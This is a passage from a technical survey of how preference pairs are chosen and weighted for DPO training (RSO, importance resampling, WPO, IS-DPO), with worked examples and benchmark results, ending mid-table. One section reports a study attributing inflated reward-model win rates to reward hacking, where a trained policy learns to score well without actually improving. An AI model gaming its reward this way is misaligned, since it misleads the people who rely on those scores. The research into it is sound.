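An accepted response leaves the pool, and $\hat r_{\max}$ becomes the highest reward among the remaining responses, so the best of these always has an acceptance probability of one.

Liu and colleagues prove that the accepted responses follow $\hat\pi$ as the number of candidates goes to infinity. They used 64 candidates, so the match is approximate. They also sampled at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which adds another error because the candidates came from a narrower distribution than the reference policy. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) correct for such a mismatch by adding $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/q)$ to $\hat r/\beta$, where $q$ is the distribution that produced the candidates. They use this correction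 when combining a model's answers to mathematics and coding problems, without any training.

RSO requires a modest amount of extra computation. It makes 67 calls to the ranking model per prompt (63 to score candidates and four to label pairs), and each call produces a single token. Liu and colleagues estimate that sampling and ranking together take less than 10% of total training time.

### Importance resampling with the same weights

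Importance resampling skips the accept-or-reject step. It divides the exponential weights by their sum and uses the results as drawing probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\hat r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j/\beta}}.$$

The reference probabilities do not appear in the formula because the candidates already occur in those proportions. Suppose a prompt has four candidates, P, Q, R and S, with rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. On the scale from step 3, these rewards correspond to probabilities of 88%, 82%, 73% and 50% of beating the baseline response under the ranking model.

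| Response | Reward | $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ | Acceptance probability | Drawing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 54.6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Q | 1.5 | 20.1 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| R | 1 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The last two columns differ only by a constant factor. The acceptance probabilities sum to 1.52, and dividing each by that total gives the drawing probability. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues point out this equivalence and note that the total is the expected number of acceptances in one pass through the candidates. The effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares) is about 2 out of 4.

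The two procedures give different results when used to draw a pair. Two independent draws by importance resampling pick the same response with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is one divided by the effective sample size. Here that is about a half, and a response paired with itself gives DPO no training signal. RSO avoids duplicates by removing each response once it is accepted, but this flattens the distribution. If it keeps two of the four candidates, P fills 47% of the places instead of 66%, and Q fills 37% instead of 24%. If it kept all four, the rewards would have no influence on the selection. RSO therefore needs many more candidates than it keeps.

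*Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contains a proof that importance resampling converges to the optimal policy as the number of candidates grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) supplies the rate for a single draw from $n$ candidates. If $\pi_n$ is the distribution of the drawn response, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_n) \le \log\left(1 + \frac{V}{n}\right),$$

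where $V$ is the variance of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the reference policy divided by the square of its mean. No general bound can shrink faster than $1/n$. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) names the practical weakness, which is that the method works poorly when the base model rarely produces high-reward responses.

These three works use importance resampling or weighting to prompt a model or to pick its answers. Little published work, if any, draws DPO pairs this way. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) is similar in that it draws DPO pairs from a chosen distribution, but it derives the probabilities from optimising how much a limited budget of labels improves the final policy, not from exponentiated rewards.

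### Small and large beta

The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply selection favours high rewards. For the same four candidates:

| $\beta$ | P | Q | R | S | Effective sample size | Expected acceptances in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, RSO keeps the eight highest-scoring candidates. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, it keeps eight at random, which amounts to ordinary self-sampling from the fine-tuned model.

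A small $\beta$ also makes the approximation worse. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 64 candidates, the bound above is at most 0.02 for $\beta = 0.5$, but it can reach about 4.5 for $\beta = 0.1$, which is too loose to be useful. The weights depend only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$, so a $\beta$ chosen for one reward model does not carry over to another with a different reward scale.

Liu and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on a summarisation task and got the best win rate at 0.5. They measured win rates with the same ranking model that had selected the pairs. Using that model should, if anything, bias the results towards greedy selection ($\beta = 0$), so the lower win rate at $\beta = 0$ than at 0.5 is informative.

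Their setup follows the statistical argument less closely than it appears to, because the DPO loss has its own coefficient, $\gamma$, which they set to 0.05. The usual DPO algebra shows that the policy minimising this loss is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\gamma}$. Because $\gamma$ is ten times smaller than $\beta$, that policy is far more concentrated than the one that supplied the pairs. In the four-candidate example, it would answer P almost every time. The experiments therefore show the effect of using pairs with better responses than the fine-tuned model usually writes, but they do not test whether pairs should come from the policy that DPO estimates.

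### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on T5, an older family of Google language models. The policy had 770 million parameters and the ranking model had 11 billion. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and continuing a dialogue helpfully (Anthropic's HH dataset). They compared three sources of pairs. Direct pairs are the human-labelled pairs in each dataset, with responses from other models. Self-sampled pairs are random responses from the fine-tuned model, labelled by the ranking model. RSO pairs differ from self-sampled pairs only in the selection step.

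The automatic measure is how often PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, chose the trained model's response over the dataset's target text. For the human measure, three raters saw one response from each of the three trained models and picked the best. All results below are for the DPO loss.

| Task, policy size and measure | Direct pairs | Self-sampled pairs | RSO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 770M, automatic win rate | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
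| TL;DR, 770M, humans' choice | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| TL;DR, 11B, automatic win rate | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| HH, 770M, automatic win rate | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| HH, 770M, humans' choice | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| HH, 11B, automatic win rate | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

On HH with the small policy, RSO beat direct pairs by 17 points. Self-sampling and relabelling accounted for 15.5 of these points and resampling for 1.4. The change from direct to self-sampled pairs also replaced the prompts and the labeller, so the 15.5 points cannot be attributed only to who wrote the responses. On TL;DR, resampling accounted for more than two thirds of the gain, but the whole gain was only about four points and shrank to one point with the 11-billion-parameter policy.

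The human raters saw a larger benefit from resampling. They chose the RSO model most often on both tasks, and on TL;DR they liked the self-sampled model less than the one trained on direct pairs. Their votes are the best evidence for RSO in the paper, but they come from 47 crowd workers comparing the outputs of T5 models, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

Another comparison suggests that exponential acceptance is not essential. Liu and colleagues also ran a knockout tournament on TL;DR, in which the ranking model compares responses in pairs and the winners meet in the next round. A tournament among all 64 self-sampled responses reached an automatic win rate of 71.1%, against 71.9% for RSO. The tournament also provided 63 pairs per prompt, compared with four for RSO, so the runs differ in more than how they favour good responses. Gaps this small are hard to interpret anyway,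 because the same paper reports both 68.5% and 69.0% for what appears to be the same self-sampled run.

Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) reran the comparison in *BRAIn* and found no benefit from RSO. They trained a Llama 7B model on HH and a separate summarisation model on TL;DR, then had Mixtral 8x7B compare the outputs with the datasets' reference responses. For direct, self-sampled and RSO pairs, the win rates were 67.0%, 66.7% and 67.2% on HH, and 60.3%, 60.6% and 60.4% on TL;DR. The differences are well within the margins of error, which are about 1.2 to 1.3 points. They trained on 32 responses per prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues kept eight, and keeping more weakens selection unless the pool of candidates grows in proportion. But self-sampling, which had produced most of the HH gain in 2023, made no difference either.

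### When the reward model is wrong

In the same rerun, the results were very different when judged by the reward model used for training. The win rate on HH rose from 54.6% with direct pairs to 87.4% with self-sampled pairs and 84.6% with RSO pairs. Pandey and colleagues attribute the gap between the reward model's results and Mixtral's to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score well without getting better.

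RSO is vulnerable to errors in its ranking model because it uses the model both to select responses and to label them. If the model overrates a bad response, that response is more likely to enter the dataset and, once there, is likely to be labelled "chosen". Such errors are not rare, since Liu and colleagues' ranking model agreed with human labels on 73% of held-out pairs for TL;DR and 70% for HH.

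Suppose that in the four-candidate example the ranking model gives S a reward of 2.5, when its true reward is 0. At $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of drawing S jumps from 1% to 64%. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives an exact formula for the cost of adopting the optimal policy for the wrong reward. In the notation used here, the KL-penalised objective falls short of its maximum by

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

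If the reference policy produces the four responses equally often, the true optimum scores about 1.52, the reference policy 1.13 and the policy based on the wrong reward 0.42. One bad score therefore makes selection worse than using the reference policy unchanged. At $\beta = 5$ the mistake would do much less harm, since it would raise the chance of S only from 20% to 29%. This is why Liu and colleagues recommend a small $\beta$ only when the reward model is accurate and robust, and in practice choose $\beta$ by validation.

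### How later methods choose pairs

Later methods mostly kept the idea of scoring a model's own samples and dropped the attempt to match the optimal policy. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. They kept every pair whose reward gap was large enough, meaning that $\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)$ exceeded a threshold such as 0.85. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, returned to random acceptance with an exponential rule, but applied it to the gap within a pair:

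$$P(\text{accept } i,j) = \exp\left(\frac{(\hat r_i-\hat r_j) - \text{largest gap}}{\beta_{\text{rs}}}\right).$$

This formula is similar to RSO's, but it selects almost the opposite pairs. The table applies all three rules to the four candidates, with RSO keeping two responses and both $\beta$ and $\beta_{\text{rs}}$ set to 0.5.

| Pair | Reward gap | Share of RSO pairs | Acceptance probability in Ada-RS | Kept by RS-DPO at 0.85 |
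|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.5 | 67% | 5% | No |
| P and R | 1 | 23% | 14% | No |
| Q and R | 0.5 | 5% | 5% | No |
| P and S | 2 | 3% | 100% | Yes |
| Q and S | 1.5 | 0.7% | 37% | No |
| R and S | 1 | 0.2% | 14% | No |

RSO mostly compares two good responses. Such pairs carry information about the choices a well-trained model still has to make, but their labels are the least reliable, because a reward model is most likely to misorder responses of similar quality. Pairs that differ widely in quality have more reliable labels, and the model learns more obvious distinctions from them. Lambert describes a related idea, delta learning, in which the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them.

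The evidence for wide gaps is decent but does not settle the comparison with RSO, which Khaki and colleagues did not run. On 300 questions from AlpacaEval, an earlier version of AlpacaEval 2, their model trained on HH prompts won 74.2% of comparisons at a threshold of 0.85. Pairing the best response with the worst gave 72.5%, and the original human-labelled pairs gave 65.3%. The standard errors are about 2.5 points, so only the advantage over the original pairs is clear. They also describe the method as robust to the quality of the reward model, but their results on another dataset, WebGPT, are mixed. A better reward model raised the win rate from 72.3% to 74.9% at a threshold of 0.85 but lowered it from 72.9% to 67.6% at 0.80.

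Ge, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to call shopping tools without needless reasoning. When they selected pairs by gap alone, the model reasoned on every request and made 63.8% of its tool calls correctly. When they added a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, accuracy rose to 89.2% and the model reasoned on 6% of requests.

Simpler rules for choosing pairs are common. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring samples if their scores differ by at least 0.5. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven points along each prompt's reward distribution, from the minimum to the maximum, and trains a separate DPO model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The term "rejection sampling" is also now used in senses other than its statistical one. Lambert uses it for fine-tuning on the top-scoring responses alone and notes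 that the method has no canonical implementation. In *Q-Reflector* (2026), "rejection-sampled DPO" means pairing a model's correct answers with its incorrect ones.

The exponential weights themselves did help when Pandey and colleagues put them inside the loss instead of using them to select pairs. For $n$ responses from the reference policy, their loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log\frac{g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_i)}{\sum_j g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_j)},$$

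where $p_i$ is the drawing probability from importance resampling and $g_{\pi_\theta}$ is the ratio of current to reference probability. With two responses, and a $p_i$ of one for the better response, this is the DPO loss with its coefficient set to one. Using the actual $p_i$ replaces the all-or-nothing label with a Bradley-Terry probability. On HH this raised the win rate judged by Mixtral from about 67% to 69.3%, and comparing all 32 responses at once raised it to 73.9%. The larger gain came from a loss that no longer works on pairs. It fits the model's relative probabilities for a whole set of responses to those of the estimated optimal policy, which is much closer to the density estimation that Liu and colleagues had in mind than RSO is.

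## Weighting pairs by their probability under the current policy

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, keeps the preference pairs generated by other models and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a measure of how probable the two responses are under the current policy. Evaluating the DPO loss already requires those probabilities, so the weights add almost no computation to training. Unlike RSO, WPO doesn't need a reward model or 64 new responses for every prompt.

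### An imagined resampling

Zhou and colleagues motivate the weights with a procedure that nobody would actually run:

1. Pick a prompt from the dataset at random.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to it.
3. If they are exactly the two responses recorded for that prompt, keep the pair with its recorded label. Otherwise discard it.

A recorded pair survives with a probability proportional to the product of its two responses' probabilities under the current policy. Multiplying the pair's loss by that product therefore has the same average effect as running the procedure:

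$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The weights change during training because the current policy changes. They alter how much each pair counts, but WPO keeps DPO's relative-margin objective, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out. Training can still widen a heavily weighted pair's margin by making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further.

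The third step discards everything the current policy would write that is not already in the dataset. The procedure can therefore imitate only the part of the policy's output that the dataset contains.

### Averaging over tokens

Raw probabilities make useless weights because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens. For example, suppose every response in two pairs has 200 tokens, and the current policy gives those tokens an average log-probability of −0.5 in both responses of the first pair and −1.5 in both responses of the second.

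| Average token log-probability | Probability of one response | Product for the pair | Length-normalised response weight | Length-normalised pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $4\times10^{-44}$ | $1\times10^{-87}$ | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| −1.5 | $5\times10^{-131}$ | $3\times10^{-261}$ | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Both products are too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which would round them to zero. Working with logarithms avoids the rounding, but the first pair would still count about $10^{173}$ times as much as the second. Even a difference of 0.01 in average log-probability per token would make one pair of 200-token responses count 55 times as much as another. Length would also have a large effect, since at an average of −0.5 a 100-token response is about $5\times10^{21}$ times as probable as a 200-token one. In any batch, one pair would have practically all the weight, so the effective sample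 size would be about one.

WPO therefore divides the log-probability by the number of tokens $|y|$ before exponentiating, which is the same as taking the $|y|$-th root of the probability:

$$w(x,y) = \Big(\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The weight is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals one divided by the perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The last two columns of the table use this formula. A pair of the first kind now counts $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as a pair of the second. In a dataset split evenly between the two kinds, the effective sample size is 63% of the number of pairs.

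With length normalisation, the weights no longer match the exact resampling argument, under which the first pair would survive about $10^{173}$ times as often as the second. The normalised weight raises each response's probability to the power $1/|y|$. Because this power depends on length, the weights do not correspond to a single flattened version of the current policy, and they can reverse the order of two responses. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token (−100 in total) is far more probable than a 300-token response with an average of −0.5 (−150 in total), but the longer response gets the larger weight. The weight therefore reflects how predictable the response is per token, on average.

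### Why the weight has no gradient

WPO treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by shrinking the weights instead of learning the preferences. Writing $W$ for the product of the two weights and $\ell = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ for the pair's DPO loss, the full gradient would be

$$\nabla_\theta(W\ell) = W\,\nabla_\theta\ell + \ell\,\nabla_\theta W.$$

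Since $\ell$ is positive, a descent step on the second term reduces $W$ by lowering the probability of both responses, including the chosen one.

The size of this effect depends on length normalisation. At the first step, $\ell = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary DPO term pushes the chosen response's log-probability up with strength $0.05\,W$. With raw probabilities as weights, the second term would push it down with strength $0.69\,W$, nearly fourteen times as hard. With length-normalised weights and a 200-token response, the downward push is only about $0.0035\,W$, but it would still matter at $\beta = 0.01$, where the DPO term falls to $0.005\,W$.

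Stopping the gradient is also consistent with interpreting the weighting as resampling. When a model is trained on freshly sampled pairs, each step holds those pairs fixed, so the update does not reward the model for making high-loss pairs less likely to be drawn.

### Aligning the weights with the policy's confidence

Differences in how predictable text is also distort the weights, even after length normalisation. A story can open in many ways, so its first tokens can have low probability even under the model that wrote them, whereas the last digit of a sum has only one correct value. A story written by the current policy can therefore get a lower weight than a factual answer written by another model.

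Zhou and colleagues correct for this by comparing each token's probability with what is typical at that position. In greedy alignment, the comparison is with the most probable token, so a response made up entirely of top choices gets a weight of one. In sampled alignment, it is with the average probability of a token drawn from the policy. A token $v$ is drawn with probability $\pi_\theta(v)$ and then has that same probability, so the average is the sum of squares:

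$$c_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2, \qquad w_{\text{sampled}}(x,y) = \Big(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{c_t}\Big)^{1/|y|}.$$

Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 at one position, and ten tokens a probability of 0.1 each at another.

| Token | Without alignment | Greedy alignment | Sampled alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely token at the confident position | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
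| Unlikely token at the confident position | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any token at the open position | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without alignment, an ordinary token at the position where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens gets almost as low a weight as a surprising token at the position where the policy concentrates its probability on a few. Both kinds of alignment give the two tokens clearly different weights.

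Under sampled alignment, the typical weight of text from the current policy is close to, but not exactly, one. At the confident position in the example, the geometric mean over sampled tokens is 0.83. Individual weights can exceed one.

In the ablation on UltraFeedback, sampled alignment did best overall, ahead of greedy alignment and no alignment, and Zhou and colleagues made it the default. They trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every pair's loss by the same constant leaves the updates almost unchanged. Alignment must therefore work by changing the pairs' relative weights. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a popular training library, lists the simpler form, WPO-style weighting with length-normalised probabilities, as an option that is off by default.

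### The missing denominator

WPO's weight contains only the numerator of the importance ratio. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the objection in an appendix. If the sampling policy $\mu$ generated the pairs, the average loss on pairs from the current policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\mu(y_1\mid x)}\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\mu(y_2\mid x)}\;\ell\right],$$

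whereas WPO with raw probabilities minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\big[\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\;\ell\big].$$

The two agree, up to a constant factor, only if $\mu$ gives every response the same probability. No useful language model does that, because a uniform policy would generate random strings of tokens. Ackermann and colleagues add that the other variants of the weight have the same fault.

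The error is easiest to see when the data need no correction. Suppose the reference policy wrote the pairs in the four-response example and training is about to begin. The current policy is the same as the sampling policy, so every importance ratio is one. But WPO gives a raw weight of 0.15 to pairs of A and D and 0.01 to pairs of B and C. Among pairs of two different responses, those of A and D make up 47% of the data but receive 77% of the total weight. Pairs containing B, the best response, make up 28% of the data but receive 12% of the weight. This has the same effect as sampling from a policy with squared probabilities, which reduces the influence of rare responses whether they are good or bad.

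Zhou and colleagues' imagined procedure is valid for estimating how often the current policy would reproduce each pair in a fixed dataset, and that estimate needs no denominator. But the dataset already reflects which responses the sampling policy tends to produce, so weighting the pairs by this estimate does not reproduce the mix that on-policy training would use.

Length normalisation invalidates the resampling argument, but it also reduces this distortion. If the current policy wrote two 200-token responses to the same prompt with average log-probabilities of −0.9 and −1.1, their weights would differ by a factor of only 1.22. Under the ideal conditions for maximum likelihood, the missing denominator would not harm the final estimate, but WPO's weights would then be useful only for their effect on a short training run.

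Ackermann and colleagues call WPO's weight a reasonable heuristic and accept that assuming a uniform sampler may be sensible when the real one is unavailable. It is unavailable for UltraFeedback. They also say that one usually has access to the sampling policy, which is true for experimenters who generate their own pairs. Those experimenters can use the full ratio if they can control its variance.

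### Results on UltraFeedback

The main test is AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4-turbo. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for the judge's taste for long answers. Trained on off-policy UltraFeedback pairs, the two models scored as follows in the first version of the paper:

| Model | DPO | WPO | Gain in points |
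|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.6% | 24.4% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2% | 33.8% | 5.6 |

The final version, which Zhou and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, averages five runs with different random seeds, and the largest gain over DPO is still 5.6 points. The scores of released models give some idea of how much one run can differ from the average. The project's code page, wzhouad's *Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO)*, lists 25.4% for the released Mistral model, one point above the average, and 33.8% for the Llama model, the same as the average.

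Averaging over seeds does not remove the uncertainty from having only 805 prompts. If the two methods' results were independent, the standard error of the gain would be about 2.1 points for Mistral and 2.3 for Llama. Because both methods answer the same prompts, the true standard error is probably smaller. The gain for Llama is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the gain for Mistral is probably real but less certain.

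Zhou and colleagues found that the weights also improved results with other preference losses, and that WPO was more stable than DPO over five epochs (passes through the data). However, accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. WPO's weights depend on how predictable a response is, so they do not favour pairs that teach correct arithmetic.

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, WPO beat DPO in three of six comparisons and lost in three, with an average difference of 0.1 points. Despite these mixed results and their objection, they write that WPO gave "a consistent improvement" over DPO. The clearest gain was on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, where three seeds gave 47.0 ± 2.2% for WPO and 43.7 ± 0.7% for DPO. On a chatbot dataset, WPO scored lower than DPO with both models. Both methods also got worse when training continued past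 100,000 samples, so the stability that Zhou and colleagues saw does not hold in every setting.

WPO had little to correct in these experiments, because the pairs were generated by the same fine-tuned model from which DPO training started. Ackermann and colleagues used length-normalised weights without alignment, the only variant they found in the public code. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how WPO performs on pairs from a mixture of other models, which is the case Zhou and colleagues designed it for.

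### How much better data adds

Zhou and colleagues also trained on hybrid data, which combine responses sampled from the model before preference training with responses from GPT-4-turbo to the same UltraFeedback prompts. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and a random other response the rejected one. For a second Llama model, they rejected the lowest-scoring response instead and broke ties in ways that reduce differences in length. The code page gives these length-controlled win rates for individual models, all trained with WPO:

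| Starting model | Off-policy pairs | Hybrid pairs, random rejected response | Hybrid pairs, worst response rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.4% | 42.9% | not listed |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.8% | 48.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.0% | not listed | 76.7% |

Changing the data raised the win rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 14.5 for Llama, several times what the weights added on off-policy pairs. For Llama, the new rule for building pairs added another 5.1 points, about as much as the total gain from weighting. However, hybrid data not only bring the pairs closer to the current policy but also add new scores, as well as responses from GPT-4-turbo, the opponent in AlpacaEval 2.

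The abstract of the final version reports 76.7% for Gemma 2, but this result provides very little evidence about the effect of weighting. According to wzhouad's model card *gemma-2-9b-it-WPO-HB*, the run used a different scoring model, ArmoRM, and paired the best response with the worst. The card lists a single seed. Zhou and colleagues did not report a DPO run on the same data, so the weights could account for several points of the result or none.

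They acknowledge that WPO narrows the gap between off-policy and on-policy training without closing it, as the third step of the imagined resampling implies.

### Chosen and rejected responses contribute differently

In the most informative ablation, Zhou and colleagues weighted pairs by the probability of only one of the two responses. Weighting by the rejected response's probability nearly matched full WPO, while weighting by the chosen response's probability often did worse than unweighted DPO.

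Nearly all of WPO's benefit comes from weighting by the rejected response's probability, and favouring chosen responses that are already probable under the current policy can make results worse. This does not fit well with the simple explanation that WPO works by making the data resemble the current policy's output. The imagined resampling treats both responses the same way, so under that explanation weighting by either one should provide part of the benefit.

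A narrower version of the explanation still fits. If the current policy might write a pair's rejected response, training on that pair corrects a mistake the policy is likely to make. Xie and colleagues' theorem about bad responses missing from the data also supports this version. Chosen responses are different, because many of those in UltraFeedback come from models stronger than the one in training, and an improbable one may contain what the model has yet to learn. Giving such pairs a low weight would then reduce the influence of the most useful examples.

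Another explanation, which does not involve matching distributions, is that lowering the probability of an already improbable response can distort the rest of the policy. Suppose a policy gives four responses the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step pushes one of them down. The table shows the result of one gradient step of size one on the scores from which the policy computes its probabilities.

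| Response pushed down | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| First | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Pushing down the most probable response spreads its probability over the others, but pushing down the least probable one shifts probability from the second and third responses to the first, even though the step did not target them. The third response loses a third of its probability, even if it is the chosen response in some pair. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this shift the squeezing effect. It argues that many rejected responses remain informative and that the downward push needs weakening only once a response has become improbable.

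*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same effect to explain why on-policy DPO often beats off-policy DPO, since rejected responses sampled from the model usually have high probability under it. It also describes a remedy that makes the rejected responses more probable before DPO starts, without reweighting the pairs. In a toy simulation, *3D-Properties* (2024) likewise found that rejected responses with a higher starting probability took longer to collapse. WPO's rejected-response weight reduces the influence of the pairs most likely to cause squeezing, so it would help even if resembling the current policy had no value in itself.

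However, the weight does little to limit updates once training is under way. In a run described in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected responses by 26 on average. For a 200-token response, that would reduce WPO's length-normalised weight by only about 12%. If avoiding squeezing explains the ablation result, most of the protection must come from the low weight that some pairs had from the start.

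The two halves of the weight also differ in a purely statistical way. The full product is the same whichever response wins, but a weight based on one response depends on the label. For example, if two equally good responses have length-normalised weights of 0.61 and 0.22, judges prefer each half the time, so a weight based only on the winner is 0.61 half the time and 0.22 the other half, while the product is always about 0.13.

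| Weighting | Weight when the more predictable response wins | Weight when the other wins | Preference for the more predictable response that DPO fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses | 0.135 | 0.135 | 50% |
| Chosen response only | 0.61 | 0.22 | 73% |
| Rejected response only | 0.22 | 0.61 | 27% |

Weighting by only the chosen response adds the difference in average log-probability to the reward gap that DPO learns. Here, that adds a full unit in favour of text that is already more predictable under the model. Weighting by only the rejected response subtracts the difference instead. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of one unit corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, although a short training run would not get that far. Chosen-only weighting therefore reinforces the model's existing tendencies and rejected-only weighting counteracts them, so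 neither cleanly isolates the effect of one half of WPO's weighting.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by reducing the weight only of pairs whose rejected response has a probability below some low threshold, and leaving all other pairs at full weight. If that recovered WPO's gain, avoiding harmful updates would be enough to explain it. If the gain also required weighting the remaining pairs by how likely the current policy is to produce their rejected responses, that would be stronger evidence that conformity matters, at least for rejected responses.

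## Using full importance ratios and limiting their variance

WPO weights a pair by the probability of its responses under the current policy and leaves out the denominator of the importance ratio. Nguyen and colleagues include one. Their method, importance-sampling direct alignment algorithms (IS-DAAs), multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)\,g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l),$$

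where $g_{\pi_\theta}$ is again the ratio of current to reference probability. With the DPO loss, they call the method IS-DPO. Every weight is one at the first step. After that, a pair gains weight if training has made its two responses more probable on balance, and loses weight if it has made them less probable. As with WPO, the weights cost almost nothing to compute.

The weights are meant to prevent over-optimisation, in which a model gets worse as training moves it further from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this in DPO and two related methods, although none of them trains a separate reward model that the policy could exploit. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes performance as typically rising and then falling as the KL divergence from the reference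 policy grows.

### Why DPO's built-in penalty works only near the reference policy

The DPO loss has no explicit KL term. Nguyen and colleagues find an implicit one by expanding the loss around the start of training. Let $h = \log g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \log g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)$, so the margin is $\beta h$. For small margins,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2h^2}{8}.$$

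The linear term falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The squared term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves the odds between the two responses away from their starting value.

If the current policy wrote both responses independently, this penalty has the same effect as a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \tfrac12 h^2\big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

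Multiplying out $h\,\nabla_\theta h$ shows why. The cross terms average to zero because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has mean zero over the policy's own responses, and each of the two remaining terms averages to the gradient of the KL divergence.

If the reference policy wrote the responses, the cross terms remain, and the gradient becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\big(\log g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y) - \bar L\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

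where $\bar L$ is the average log-ratio over the reference policy's responses. A training step against this gradient raises responses with a log-ratio below average and lowers those above it. These pushes sum to zero, so if training has halved the probability of every response in the data, the penalty does nothing to restore it. Nguyen and colleagues split the expression into two parts and stress the one that lowers both responses in a pair. The other part offsets it on average, so the fault is better described as the lack of any net pull back towards the data.

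They use cosine similarity to compare the directions of the two gradients in the four-response example. It is 1 when the directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. As $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.05, the similarity between the unweighted penalty's gradient and the KL gradient drops quickly and can become negative. The figures below come from a simplified calculation in which each response has its own adjustable score and the current policy has reached the optimal one.

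| $\beta$ | Similarity to the KL gradient, unweighted | Similarity with full importance weights |
|---|---|---|
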